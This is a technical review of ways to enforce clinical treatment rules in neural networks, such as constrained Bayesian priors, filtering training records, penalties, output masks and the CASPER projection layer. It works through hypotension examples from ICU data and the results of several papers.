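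Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most accurate of the usual methods. It treats each setting of the weights as a position on a landscape, where lower ground means a better fit to both the rule and the records. The program gives a simulated ball a random push, lets it roll, and then keeps or rejects its new position using a test that corrects for errors in the simulation. Each position it keeps is a complete network. For their 2019 toy examples, Yang and colleagues discarded the first 10,000 samples, then kept every tenth one until they had 1,000. Their networks had only ten hidden nodes, and the method becomes too slow for large networks. The constraint usually requires smaller simulation steps, which slows sampling further.

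The experiments on the hypotension data used Stein variational gradient descent, which adjusts multiple complete copies of the network together, in this case 50. Each copy moves towards weights that fit better, while a repelling term keeps the copies apart so they don't all settle on the same solution. After 1,500 rounds, the 50 networks together approximate the posterior.

Other researchers use methods that need less computation. Sam and colleagues mainly add random noise to ordinary training, so that the weights keep moving among good settings instead of settling on one. Huang and colleagues also fit a normal distribution to each weight, which is fast but ignores how the weights depend on each other.

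With every method, the final prediction is an average over the sampled networks. If 45 of 50 networks give action a probability of 0.97 and the other five give it 0.2, the average is about 0.89. The predicted class is action, so the prediction does not count towards the violation rate, although five of the networks would have broken the rule on their own.

### Learning the prior once for several datasets

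The construction described so far runs the sampled states through the network throughout training, and must do so again for every new dataset. The 2020 paper offers an amortized variant, which does this computation once and reuses the result across datasets. It starts with an adjustable distribution over the weights, for example one in which each weight has its own average and spread. An optimiser then adjusts these numbers, without using treatment labels, until networks drawn from the distribution obey the rule as well as possible. Several hospitals can then train on their own records in the usual way, starting from this prior.

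Sam and colleagues extend this idea to any requirement that researchers can write as a loss, a number that grows as a model strays further from it. They describe the OC-BNN as a special case of their framework. For the hypotension rules, with h(x) as the network's output for treatment, the loss is

φ(x) = 1 − h(x) if x is in the constrained region and h(x) is below 1, and 0 otherwise.

They then choose the prior q to maximise

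E_q[−Σ φ(x)² / 2τ²] − KL(q ‖ p).

The first part is the average penalty for networks drawn from q, and a smaller τ makes it stricter. The second part measures how far q is from the ordinary weight prior, p, which keeps the optimiser from reaching extreme weights just to satisfy the rule. The loss is computed on real patients' measurements, without their labels, rather than on invented patient states.

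Networks drawn from the ordinary prior had an average loss of 0.2867 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.0006 for networks drawn from the learned prior. These networks had not yet been trained on treatment labels, so the learned prior itself can capture the rule almost completely.

A learned prior fits only one network design, so a hospital that wants more hidden nodes cannot reuse it directly. Sam and colleagues therefore train a second prior for the larger network to give similar predictions to the original on the same unlabelled data. With one such method, the average loss in the larger network was 0.004, compared with 0.2932 for an ordinary prior. This approach also lets a hospital share the effect of a rule when it can't share the rule itself, for example because it derived the thresholds from private patient data. But the recipients then can't read the rule and challenge it.

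### Why the prior gives no guarantee

The score is above zero for every probability strictly between zero and one, so a low score makes a network that breaks the rule improbable under the posterior, but not impossible. Enough contrary labels can also outweigh the pseudo-observations, as they should in Bayesian inference if the rule is a belief. A hospital that regards the rule as a prohibition will want a stronger mechanism, such as an output mask.

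The prior also scores the network only at the sampled states, so predictions for other states are free to vary, although in practice neighbouring patients usually get similar predictions. Approximating the posterior adds further errors. Two NeurIPS reviewers noticed that some predictions in Yang and colleagues' figures still broke the constraints. A third wanted an upper bound on ε that depended on the number of data points, because the method did not guarantee that a chosen ε would hold.

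Because the network tends to make similar predictions for neighbouring inputs, a constraint can also worsen predictions outside its region. In a two-dimensional toy example, the network was required to predict the "green" class inside a square. A reviewer pointed out that the green area spread well beyond the square, and considered the ordinary network's predictions there more reasonable. Similarly, in a hospital, a rule for patients with failing kidneys could also raise the predicted need for treatment in patients whose kidneys are nearly normal. The violation rate does not capture this because it counts only patients inside the region.

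Rejection sampling offers more certainty, because it checks each network drawn from the posterior against the constraint and discards any that break it. In a toy regression problem, Yang and colleagues had to reject every sample from the ordinary Bayesian network but only 4% of those from the OC-BNN. The constrained prior therefore made a strict check practical, at about 104 draws for every 100 usable networks.

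That figure comes from a small problem with a simple constraint. A hospital might have 50 rules, and if each independently excluded 4% of the networks, only about 13% would pass them all. The check also covers only the states that someone tests, so a network that passes could still break a rule for a patient with an unusual combination of measurements. Because a standard classifier never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the check can't require zero probability for forbidden actions and has to use a weaker standard, such as requiring the predicted class to be permitted.

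### Many features, large networks and wrong rules

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling the constrained region becomes difficult when patients have many features. Even if a program only records each feature as high or low, eight features form 256 combinations. The 776 diagnosis and drug counts described earlier would form more than 10²³³, too many for a few dozen or even a few million samples to cover.

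If the sampler draws each feature independently, many of the resulting patients will be medically implausible, and the prior will often constrain predictions for people who will never be admitted. Using real patients' measurements avoids this and doesn't require their labels, but these measurements are scarce for the rare conditions where a rule would help most.

Network size is another limitation, as acknowledged in the 2020 paper. Keeping 50 copies of a network with 42,600 weights is easy, but the transformer that Lyu and colleagues trained to forecast ICU events has 79 million weights, about 1,900 times as many, and many current models are far larger. When Sam and colleagues repeated the hypotension task in 2024, they still used small networks, with at most 96 nodes in a hidden layer.

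*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) applies a related kind of prior to richer data, predicting deaths in hospital from MIMIC-IV measurements combined with chest X-rays. As in the OC-BNN, the prior favours weights that give the desired predictions on a chosen set of inputs, but here those predictions should be uncertain. The inputs include deliberately damaged records, such as measurements in reverse order, and patients whose X-ray and measurements seem to disagree. The prior needs no rule from an expert, but it also doesn't prohibit any prediction. The model can then refer its least certain cases to a clinician. It was better than the alternatives they tested at choosing which cases to refer, and about as accurate overall.

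A wrong rule is harder to deal with because the formula gives it the same weight as a correct one. Suppose an expert types 22 instead of 2.2 for the lactate threshold. The constrained region then covers only patients with extremely high lactate and excludes most of those the rule was meant to protect. Typing 0.22 would extend the rule to virtually everyone with low bicarbonate. Plentiful records may correct such a mistake, but the mistaken rule determines the prediction where records are sparse.

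One possible safeguard is to learn from the data how strictly a constraint should apply. Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026), in *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*, try this on a simulated battery. They give each constraint a tolerance, r, which is the variance of the allowed deviation, and learn it along with the weights. The constraint is hard when r is near zero and has little effect when r is large.

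The paper tested two physical laws, one about voltages and one about heat. The learned tolerance was about 0.000014 for the voltage law but stayed near 0.14 for the heat law, which the paper attributes to differences in measurement noise. But for the heat law, the prior on the logarithm of r had a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and after training these were −1.99 and 1.00, so the data provided almost no information about how strictly that law should apply.

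The method handles only linear equations, so it can't yet express a rule like "treat this patient". If it were applied to hospital records in which staff often overlooked a dangerous condition, the rule would look loose in the data, and the model would learn to relax it where it matters most.

### Competing rules

Most hospitals have many rules, and a prior that multiplies the rules' scores together needs a weight for each rule. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when these weights are poorly chosen. They compared an ordinary Bayesian neural network, an adapted OC-BNN and their own method on learning a curve from noisy data that covered only part of its range. The curve had to stay between a lower and an upper bound and never decrease. They evaluated each method on 200 test points.

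The ordinary network broke the upper bound at 77 points. With equal weights on the three rules, the OC-BNN kept within both bounds, but its curve fell at 84 points, which broke the third rule. Giving the third rule four times the weight of the others left 83 very small violations. At eight times the weight, the curve no longer fell, but it exceeded the upper bound at 67 points. All three rules can hold at once, since Huang and colleagues' own method broke none of them. Their method automatically raises a rule's weight during training for as long as the network keeps breaking it.

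The comparison is somewhat unfair to the OC-BNN. Huang and colleagues had to modify it to handle the third rule, and they tried only six combinations of weights. Their own method ended with weights of about 4, 14 and 6, and none of the six combinations was close to these. Still, the OC-BNN predicted the true curve more accurately than the ordinary network did with all six combinations.

The two rules in the 2020 hypotension experiment both require treatment, so they cannot conflict in this way, but other rules could. For example, a rule that requires fluids in sepsis and one that limits fluids in heart failure both apply to a patient with both conditions. The balance between them would depend on their Dirichlet parameters and the number of states sampled for each, so an engineer choosing a sample size could inadvertently make a clinical decision.

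### What remains of the prior after training

Sam and colleagues' version of the hypotension task also tests how much of a rule's effect remains after training on labelled data. They took hourly measurements from the ICU stays of 13,944 patients and trained on 2,000 of the resulting rows. Before training, the average loss was 0.0006 with the learned prior and 0.2867 with the ordinary one. After training, it was 0.1619 and 0.1624. Each figure has a standard error of 0.0005, so the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The two models also predicted treatment about equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.70.

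The paper suggests that the rules overlap with what a model can learn from the labels, and that 2,000 labelled rows were enough to make the rules unnecessary. This may explain why the two models ended up alike, but with a loss of 0.16, neither came close to fully satisfying the rules. The learned prior had almost eliminated this loss, and training brought most of it back.

The definition of treatment may have contributed. An hour counted as treated only if the patient was receiving a drug such as norepinephrine or dobutamine. A patient who received only fluids was therefore labelled "no treatment", even though fluids are a recognised response to low blood pressure. As a result, the labels contradict the rule more often than the doctors did.

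A weak prior is another possible cause. Sam and colleagues tuned the weight given to the prior in training, but for this task they considered only values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. At weights this small, even a prior that captures the rule almost perfectly may have had little influence on the trained network.

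## Sparse and conflicting records: what happens when data meet the rule

Contrary labels can outweigh a constrained prior, so the prior's effect after training depends largely on the records from the constrained region. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training the same network with and without those records.

### When records and rules agree or disagree

Records support an action for a kind of patient if they contain enough cases in which staff took it. An action can have support without being permitted, and the reverse:

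| | Rule permits the action | Rule forbids the action |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the records | Agreement, e.g. norepinephrine in septic shock | Conflict, e.g. no treatment at a pressure of 58 |
| Rare in the records | Little to learn from, e.g. treatment for a group that staff tend to overlook | Agreement with few cases, e.g. penicillin after a confirmed severe allergy |

The constraint rarely changes the model's prediction when a permitted action is common in the records. But the model can still propose a forbidden action that is rare in the records, by analogy with similar patients. For example, if penicillin is a common treatment for pneumonia and very few patients in the records have a confirmed allergy, the model may recommend it to an allergic patient who otherwise resembles the rest.

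Sometimes the records contain no examples of an action the rule requires, so ordinary training gives the model no reason to choose it. When a forbidden action is common in the records, ordinary training rewards the model for repeating it.

In 2020, Yang and colleagues described two similar uses for constraints: adding information where data are sparse and correcting biased data. They presented that year's hypotension task as an example of sparse data. The rule in their 2019 experiment, which requires action whenever mean arterial pressure is below 65, covers a region with many records.

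### A crowded region

The 2019 dataset had 298,000 rows, and about 173,000 (58%) fell in the constrained region. Low pressure is common in intensive care. *Mean arterial pressure and mortality in patients with distributive shock* covers 5,347 MIMIC-III patients whose blood vessels had widened too much, as happens in septic shock. Of these patients, 93.4% had at least one reading below 65, and 62.0% stayed below 65 for two hours or more. These figures include time on vasopressors, so many of those hours would be labeled "action" and agree with the rule.

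Other records fit the rule less well. In *Towards actionable hypotension prediction*, Koebe, Saibel and colleagues (2025) studied when ICU staff start catecholamines, which they define as norepinephrine and six other drugs that support the circulation. They divided MIMIC-III stays into 7.26 million overlapping two-hour windows and checked whether staff started one of these drugs in the following 15 minutes. Staff did so after 13,364 windows (0.18%). In half of those, the last pressure reading was 67 or higher, so staff often acted before the pressure fell to the threshold.

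Clinicians also often started no treatment after the pressure had fallen below the threshold. The lowest reading was 64 or less in about a quarter of the windows without a start (1.8 million). This figure can't be read as a count of oversights, because many of the patients were probably already receiving fluids or one of the drugs, and a single low reading can appear in eight overlapping windows. Still, it shows that the threshold describes practice poorly. The last reading alone predicted starts with an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.822 for a model that used 37 features, including trends in pressure and current treatments.

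The definition of the label also affects how often the records conflict with the rule. Koebe and colleagues look for new starts, so an hour in which a patient has been on norepinephrine since the morning counts as a negative. In the 2020 hypotension task, the same hour counts as "action" because the patient received more than zero vasopressor.

### The 2019 experiment

Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary Bayesian network and an OC-BNN on all rows of their balanced, nine-feature dataset, in which "action" means a vasopressor or intravenous fluids. They then trained both again after removing every row with a pressure below 65. This removal, called constraint filtering, leaves the rule as the only direct source of information about that region.

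| | Records kept: ordinary | Records kept: OC-BNN | Records removed: ordinary | Records removed: OC-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.745 | 0.741 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Training violations | 0.151 | 0.149 | N/A | N/A |
| Test accuracy | 0.660 | 0.665 | 0.647 | 0.649 |
| Test F1 | 0.746 | 0.748 | 0.725 | 0.736 |
| Test violations | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

The original table swaps these headings, with "filtered" above the columns shown here as "records kept". This is almost certainly a mistake, because training violations can be "N/A" only if no training row lies in the region, which is true only after filtering. Also, according to the caption, violations fell by a factor of three "with filtration", and the only such fall is from 0.117 to 0.039.

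With the headings corrected, the constrained prior worked well when the region contained no data and made almost no difference when it contained plenty. Yang and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

The paper defines the violation rate as the share of predictions on held-out points that break the constraint, which could mean all held-out points or only those in the region. The other scores suggest that it means only those in the region. The accuracy and F1 figures imply that the constrained network trained on filtered data predicted treatment for about 4.6 percentage points more of the test rows than the ordinary one. If the violation rate covered all test rows, its drop from 0.117 to 0.039 would mean that 7.8% of them had switched to treatment. If it covers only the region, and the region again holds 58% of the rows, the drop amounts to 4.5% of all rows, which is much closer to the 4.6-point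 difference.

The ordinary network broke the rule slightly less often without the region's records (0.117) than with them (0.132), so filtering did not cause its failures here. One likely reason is that staff treat more patients as pressure falls towards 65, and a network that learns this trend will continue it below 65. When the records were included, the network also learned which kinds of low-pressure patients staff tended to leave untreated.

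The prior has to outweigh the labels for those patients, and it was too weak to do so. With Dirichlet parameters of 10 and 0.01, each sampled state has about as much influence as ten treated patients when the network is undecided. Yang and colleagues do not report how many states they sampled for this task. If they sampled 50, as in their test on arm movements, the prior had about as much influence as 500 treated patients in a region with about 173,000 real rows.

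### How many records it takes to outweigh a rule

A simplified calculation shows where the balance tips. Suppose every patient in the region has the same probability of treatment, a. The prior uses five sampled states with the 2020 Dirichlet parameters, which together count as 195 imaginary labels for action and 5 against. The hospital also has n real records from the region, and staff treated 40% of those patients. The posterior is proportional to

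a^(195 + 0.4n) × (1 − a)^(5 + 0.6n),

assuming that the ordinary weight prior has no further effect on a. This peaks at

a = (195 + 0.4n) / (200 + n).

| Real records, n | Estimated probability of action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.56 |
| 950 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 |

The estimate falls below one half after 950 records, and the predicted class changes to "no action" for everyone in the region. The violation rate then jumps from zero to 100%, although the probability has been declining smoothly.

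More generally, if the prior uses m sampled states and staff treated a share q of the patients, with q below one half, the prediction changes after

n = 38m / (1 − 2q)

records. If staff treated only 14% of the patients, five sampled states would hold out for just 264 records. If they treated 49%, the same five states would hold out for 9,500. To withstand 173,000 records at 40%, the engineer would need at least 911 sampled states.

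Copying rows to balance the classes also changes the result. If an engineer includes each treated patient twice, 40 treated and 60 untreated patients become 80 and 60, and the share treated rises to 57%. The estimate then never falls below one half, however many records the hospital adds. The model appears to obey the rule, but the copying produced that result, and the rule may have contributed very little.

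A real network doesn't give all patients in a region the same probability. Yang and colleagues (2020) show a toy network that fits a curve to six noisy data points and three constraints placed along the true curve. The network has enough capacity to bend its curve towards both, so it overfits. A large clinical network could similarly satisfy the rule at the sampled states but fit contrary labels for the patients in between.

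The same paper includes a test in which the constraint did override contrary labels. The data covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, labeled with risk ratings from COMPAS, a commercial program that a ProPublica investigation had found to be racially biased. The constraint required predictions to match whether each person had reoffended. It narrowed the racial gap in the network's high-risk ratings. The share rated high-risk fell from 0.355 to 0.335 among African American defendants and rose from 0.108 to 0.306 among other defendants. Accuracy against the COMPAS labels fell from 0.837 to 0.708, as it should when the labels are wrong.

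The dataset was small, and Yang and colleagues also tightened the learned prior before training by dividing its variance parameters by 30 to 40. A hospital could make a clinical rule prevail in the same way, but someone would have to decide how much to tighten the prior, and they couldn't base that decision on the records if the records were in dispute.

### The 2020 experiment

Yang and colleagues tested only the filtered condition for the 2020 hypotension task, which had 405,000 rows and eight features. They removed all training rows where either rule applied (signs of failing kidneys, or high lactate with low bicarbonate) and upsampled the treated rows, which were the minority.

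| | Ordinary network | OC-BNN |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.713 | 0.735 |
| Training F1 | 0.548 | 0.565 |
| Test accuracy | 0.738 | 0.706 |
| Test F1 | 0.222 | 0.290 |
| Violations | 0.783 | 0.136 |

The violation rate fell to about a sixth of its former value. Accuracy also fell, from 0.738 to 0.706, which means about 2,200 more errors on the test set of 69,000 rows, although the paper describes the two networks as equal in predictive accuracy. If F1 has its usual meaning, the OC-BNN correctly predicted treatment on 6.0% of the test rows, up from 3.7%, while the share of rows with false alarms rose by 5.5 percentage points. That is about 2.4 extra false alarms for each extra treatment it predicted correctly. Some of these false alarms may have been for patients whom staff should have treated, but the scores don't distinguish them from real false alarms.

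Yang and colleagues measured violations on 5,000 points sampled from the constrained region, not on patients. The ordinary network broke a rule at about 3,900 of these points and the OC-BNN at 680. Neither rule includes blood pressure, so the sample can include points with high lactate, low bicarbonate and normal pressure. A network that learned from real patients to treat low pressure would predict no action at many of these points. The ordinary network's violation rate of 0.783 is therefore weak evidence of how often it would fail real patients, and it isn't comparable with the 2019 rates, which came from held-out records.

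Sampled points are also an easy test, because the prior already evaluates the network at points from the same region. The OC-BNN still broke a rule at one in seven points, even though no records in its training data contradicted the rule.

### How much of the failure came from filtering

The ordinary network in the 2020 experiment was trained without records of patients from either constrained region, which could account for part of its 78% violation rate. The paper reports no clinical run that included those records, so it does not show how large that part is.

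Two other experiments include such a comparison, and they support different conclusions. In the 2019 experiment, removing the records did not increase the ordinary network's violations. But a network can easily satisfy a rule about a single threshold by continuing a trend, and this may not be as easy when the rule concerns an unusual combination of laboratory values.

The second comparison, a credit-scoring test in the 2020 paper, measured how far people under 35 had to reduce their use of available credit before the network stopped predicting financial distress. The true figure was 0.287. An ordinary network trained on everyone gave 0.419, and one trained without anyone under 35 gave 0.529. Removing the group therefore accounted for 0.110 of the second network's 0.242 excess, or about 45%.

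For the hypotension task, the answer depends on how often staff treated the patients whose records Yang and colleagues removed. If staff treated most of them, an ordinary network trained on all the records would probably have learned to predict treatment, and the OC-BNN's advantage would come largely from correcting a problem the filter created. If staff treated few of them, the ordinary network would still have broken the rules, but the OC-BNN would have been trained on thousands of labels that contradicted the rules. The 2019 results suggest that its prior might then have made little difference. The experiment avoided both conditions and tested the prior where it was most likely to look useful.

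A fuller test would also train both networks on all the records, and measure violations on held-out patients in the region as well as at the sampled points. It would also report the share of those patients whom staff treated. Without this share, a violation rate is hard to interpret, because a model that matched every label could still break the rule often.

### Why staff left patients untreated

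Records that contradict the rule may be correct decisions that the features fail to explain, rather than mistakes, as the case for filtering assumes. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and the dataset omits it, B looks like the better treatment and doctors seem to choose wrongly 25% of the time, although every choice was right.

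Their method estimates how much missing information it would take to make the doctors' decisions look right. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from people's actions to the goals that would explain them, expressed as a numerical reward for each action. The method first finds the single reward function that best explains all patients' treatments from the recorded data. It then freezes that function and gives each patient n a set of adjustments, z_n, that make particular actions more or less attractive in particular states. The aim is to

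minimise Σ ‖z_n‖, subject to a total mismatch between recorded and optimal actions of at most ζ.

Here ‖z_n‖ is the total size of one patient's adjustments, and ζ (zeta) sets how closely the explanation must fit. Large adjustments mean the records would have to be missing a lot for the doctors to have been right.

In principle, a hospital could run this analysis before filtering and see whether the largest adjustments fall in the constrained region. But the method assumes that doctors act almost optimally, so it would also treat a real oversight as missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their interpretation to people who trust the doctors' expertise more than the data collection. A rule's author assumes roughly the opposite. Choosing between these assumptions requires evidence from outside the dataset.

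MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026), in *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, interviewed 18 intensive care consultants in Edinburgh about their targets. Twelve used 65 mmHg as their standard and six used something else. Several described patients for whom they would accept less. One aimed for about 55 mmHg in aortic regurgitation, where blood leaks back into the heart and a higher pressure can worsen the leak. Another accepted 55 to 60 mmHg in young, fit patients. Some allowed a lower pressure when the aorta had torn, to stop the tear from spreading, and several questioned the need to pursue a number if the patient was alert and producing urine.

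These exceptions don't explain all untreated low pressures. MacKay and colleagues also monitored 66 patients in the same unit, of whom 53 (80%) had an initial target of exactly 65. Targets hardly varied with age, diagnosis or other illnesses, despite what the consultants had said about tailoring them. Fifty-five of the 66 patients had at least one spell of five minutes or more below their own target. So some untreated hours in a hospital database are probably deliberate, and others are probably lapses or brief dips.

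### Whether to filter

Filtering has a clear advantage when the records contain harmful habits. Researchers have found such habits in sepsis records, and a policy trained on those records can reproduce them. With the records removed, the prior does not have to outweigh them, so nobody has to choose a strength for it, such as 911 sampled states. Filtering is also a sensible way to simulate a hospital with no records of a rare condition, so it is useful in research even if nobody filters a deployed model's data.

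Filtering out records may reduce overall accuracy only slightly. In the 2019 experiment, removing 58% of the rows lowered the ordinary network's test accuracy from 0.660 to 0.647. But the labels in that experiment had only two values. In a task that distinguishes fluids from vasopressors, the records of patients with very low pressure are the main evidence about which treatment staff choose for them. Because the rule permits either treatment, a model trained without those records has to infer the choice from patients with higher pressure.

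An engineer could keep the treated patients and remove only the untreated ones. This preserves the information about the choice of treatment, but leaves "action" as the only label in the region. The model would learn the rule as though staff had never made an exception, and a reviewer might not notice the rule because it is hidden in the selection of data.

The loss of exceptions is harder to repair. A patient with aortic regurgitation and a pressure of 57 may be in the records because a consultant decided not to treat that pressure. A network could learn this exception if it had a feature for the condition, but filtering removes every example. Without that feature, the network could not learn the exception even from unfiltered records, which would only make it less certain about treating everyone in the region.

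Filtering also removes the data that could reveal a mistake in the rule. The 2019 rule conflicts with the lower target that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign now suggests for older patients. A filter based on that rule would have deleted every record in which doctors left an older patient's pressure of 62 untreated, and the prior would have taught the model to treat such patients. A model trained on all the records would at least have shown that doctors' decisions for this group conflicted with the rule. A hospital certain enough of a rule to delete all contrary evidence could instead override the model's prediction whenever the rule applies, which requires no special training.

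A more cautious approach is to take the records out of training but keep them for review. Clinicians could read a sample of the untreated cases and decide which were exceptions, which were oversights and which depended on facts missing from the table. They could then add the exceptions to the rule's condition. In Edinburgh, all 66 patients had a pressure target in their medical notes. A rule could use that target instead of a fixed 65, so an untreated pressure of 57 in a patient with a target of 55 would no longer count as a conflict.

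## Penalties, masks and layers that guarantee compliance

A network trained on carefully reviewed records can still break a sound rule, so a hospital that needs compliance has to decide where to enforce the rule. Engineers can add a penalty to the training loss, the number that training minimizes. They can also apply a mask, which removes forbidden actions from the model's output, or add a projection layer, which moves the output to the nearest one that satisfies the rule. A penalty acts only during training, while masks and projection layers act on every prediction.

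### Why a penalty guarantees nothing for the next patient

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define a penalty that later work often uses as a baseline. For a choice among a few actions, it is

penalty = −log(total probability of the permitted actions).

Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus w times the penalty, where the weight w sets how heavily violations count. The penalty is 0.69 when the model puts half its probability on permitted actions and 0.01 when it puts 99% there. Equivalent rules have equal penalties, so an expert can write either "do not choose no action" or "choose one of the three treatments" with the same result.

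The penalty needs no labels, which makes it most useful where labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits, with the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% when 100 images were labelled. With the full set of labels, accuracy was about 99.3% whether or not they used the penalty.

When labels contradict the rule, the result depends on w. Suppose, as before, that staff treated 40% of the patients in the constrained region, and that the model gives all of them the same probability of treatment, a. The average loss is

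−0.4 log a − 0.6 log(1 − a) − w log a,

which is lowest at a = (0.4 + w) / (1 + w). The predicted class changes to treatment once w exceeds 0.2. A weight of 1 gives a probability of 0.70 and a weight of 50 gives 0.99, but no finite weight gives exactly 1. In effect, the penalty adds w imaginary treated patients for every real one. It therefore keeps its influence as the records accumulate, unlike the OC-BNN's prior, which adds a fixed number.

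*OptArgus* (2026), a system that looks for errors in optimisation models written by language models, counts replacing a hard constraint with a penalty as an error. With a penalty, the solver can break a rule that it was required to satisfy, as long as the solution scores better overall.

Because training minimises an average, a low penalty can also hide a serious failure. If one patient in 10,000 has a probability of treatment of only 0.01, that patient adds 0.0005 to the average penalty. Training is unlikely to correct this if doing so makes predictions worse for others. A new patient may also differ from everyone in the training data, and *LMI-Net* (2026) warns that penalties are especially unreliable in that case. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, in medicine, training-time methods need enough examples of the constrained subgroup, and that the patients to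 whom a decisive rule applies are often rare.

The benefit also varies widely between tasks. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) used Xu and colleagues' penalty to train networks that predict paths. On small grids, it raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 75.2%. On larger maps from the video game Warcraft II, the share rose only from 56.9% to 61.2%, which left well over a third of paths invalid.

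### Removing the forbidden action

A mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

p′(y) = p(y) / Z if y is permitted, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability that the model originally gave to the permitted actions. Suppose a model gives the patient with a mean arterial pressure of 58 a probability of 0.50 for no action, 0.30 for fluids, 0.15 for a vasopressor and 0.05 for both, and the rule forbids no action. Then Z is 0.50, and the mask doubles the probability of each treatment to give 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Fluids remain twice as probable as a vasopressor, because the mask changes nothing about the model's preferences among the permitted actions.

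The forbidden action now has a probability of exactly zero. The constraint is formally hard, and it holds whether a program picks the most probable action, samples one from the distribution or lists every action above a probability threshold.

The same idea works for doses. If the rule requires at least 2,100 millilitres of fluid, a program can cut off the part of the predicted distribution below that volume and rescale the remainder. This is harder when a rule links several continuous quantities, because rescaling then requires an integral over an irregular region. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, calculate this integral exactly by modelling the distribution with polynomials, although the computation required grows with the number of quantities and the complexity of the rule. They tested the layer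 on the movements of people filmed by drones.

Engineers can add a mask to a finished model or train with it. With the mask in place during training, the label of an untreated patient in the constrained region has zero probability, so its loss, −log 0, is infinite. Engineers then have to remove such records, which is constraint filtering with all its drawbacks, or train without the mask and add it afterwards.

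A mask also works only if the available data show when its rule applies. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates treatment policies learned from a stroke registry, describes six masking rules. Two of them, on drug allergies and statins in liver disease, never took effect because the registry lacked the necessary columns.

Dai and colleagues found a related weakness in EndoGov, a system that sorts patients with endometrial cancer into risk groups. Guidelines place tumours with a mutation in the POLE gene in the low-risk group, even if they look aggressive under the microscope, and EndoGov applies such rules as fixed overrides. In one dataset, its final answer broke the rule for 0.93% of the patients to whom an override applied. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the system did not detect the molecular finding, so the override was not triggered.

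The risk is greater if a network has to learn the rule's conditions. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example in which a network must match four outputs to the digits 0 to 3 and is trained only on the rules that two pairs of outputs each add up to 3. Eight matchings satisfy both rules, but only one is correct. Similarly, a network that learned to recognise comfort care only by satisfying treatment rules could obey every rule and still misidentify which patients are receiving comfort care.

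### Moving the output to the nearest permitted one

Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, take a different approach. Their layer looks for the list of probabilities closest to the model's own, measured by squared distance, in which a permitted action comes out on top. To make fluids the top choice for the patient above, it averages the probabilities of fluids and no action, which gives 0.40 for each, and then separates them by a small margin. With a margin of 0.01, the results are as follows:

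| | No action | Fluids | Vasopressor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After a mask | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After CASPER | 0.395 | 0.405 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Making a vasopressor or the combination the top choice would require larger changes. Konathala and colleagues prove that the nearest solution always promotes the permitted action that already had the highest probability. For a single decision, CASPER and a mask therefore yield the same action.

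Their other probabilities differ greatly. A program that samples an action from CASPER's output would still choose "no action" about 40% of the time. One that displays every option above 0.35 would show "no action" alongside fluids. CASPER's guarantee covers only the top choice, so its violation rate is zero even though its output meets the formal constraint only with a tolerance of at least 0.395.

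The guarantee can also fail when a program averages several networks, as a Bayesian neural network does. Suppose a second network gives the same probabilities but with fluids and a vasopressor swapped. CASPER makes fluids the top choice for one network and a vasopressor the top choice for the other. When the two corrected outputs are averaged, fluids and a vasopressor each have a probability of about 0.28, and the forbidden choice, "no action", is on top again with 0.395. The layer therefore has to come after the averaging. Masking doesn't have this problem, because an action with zero probability in every output also has zero probability in the average.

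### Rules that link several outputs

With only four options, masking is simpler and more thorough than projection. CASPER is meant for models that make many linked decisions at once, where listing every permitted combination would take too long.

It handles the outputs one at a time, in an order chosen by the engineer. For each output, it works out which values the rules still permit after the earlier choices, keeps the model's preferred value if it is among them, and otherwise applies the projection. The difficulty is that an early choice can leave a later output with no permitted value. For example, suppose a model decides first on fluids and then on a vasopressor, under two invented rules:

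- Give fluids, a vasopressor or both.
- Give a vasopressor only with fluids.

If the program starts by choosing no fluids, one rule requires a vasopressor and the other forbids it. CASPER avoids this by compiling the rules before it processes any patient's data. It starts from the last output, finds sets of rules that could leave that output without a permitted value, and combines each set into a new rule about the earlier outputs. The two rules above combine into "give fluids", which the program applies at the first decision. If the rules cannot all hold together, the compiler reports this.

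Compilation can be slow when many outputs depend on one another. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of earlier outputs linked to any one output, including links created by the combined rules. For yes-or-no outputs, 20 such links can multiply the work by about two million.

The order of the outputs can also affect the decision. Suppose a rule forbids giving a fluid bolus and a diuretic in the same hour, and the model gives the bolus a probability of 0.55 and the diuretic 0.95. CASPER keeps whichever comes first and rejects the other. If the two probabilities are independent, giving only the diuretic is about 16 times as probable as giving only the bolus. Both orders satisfy the rule, so the violation rate would be the same.

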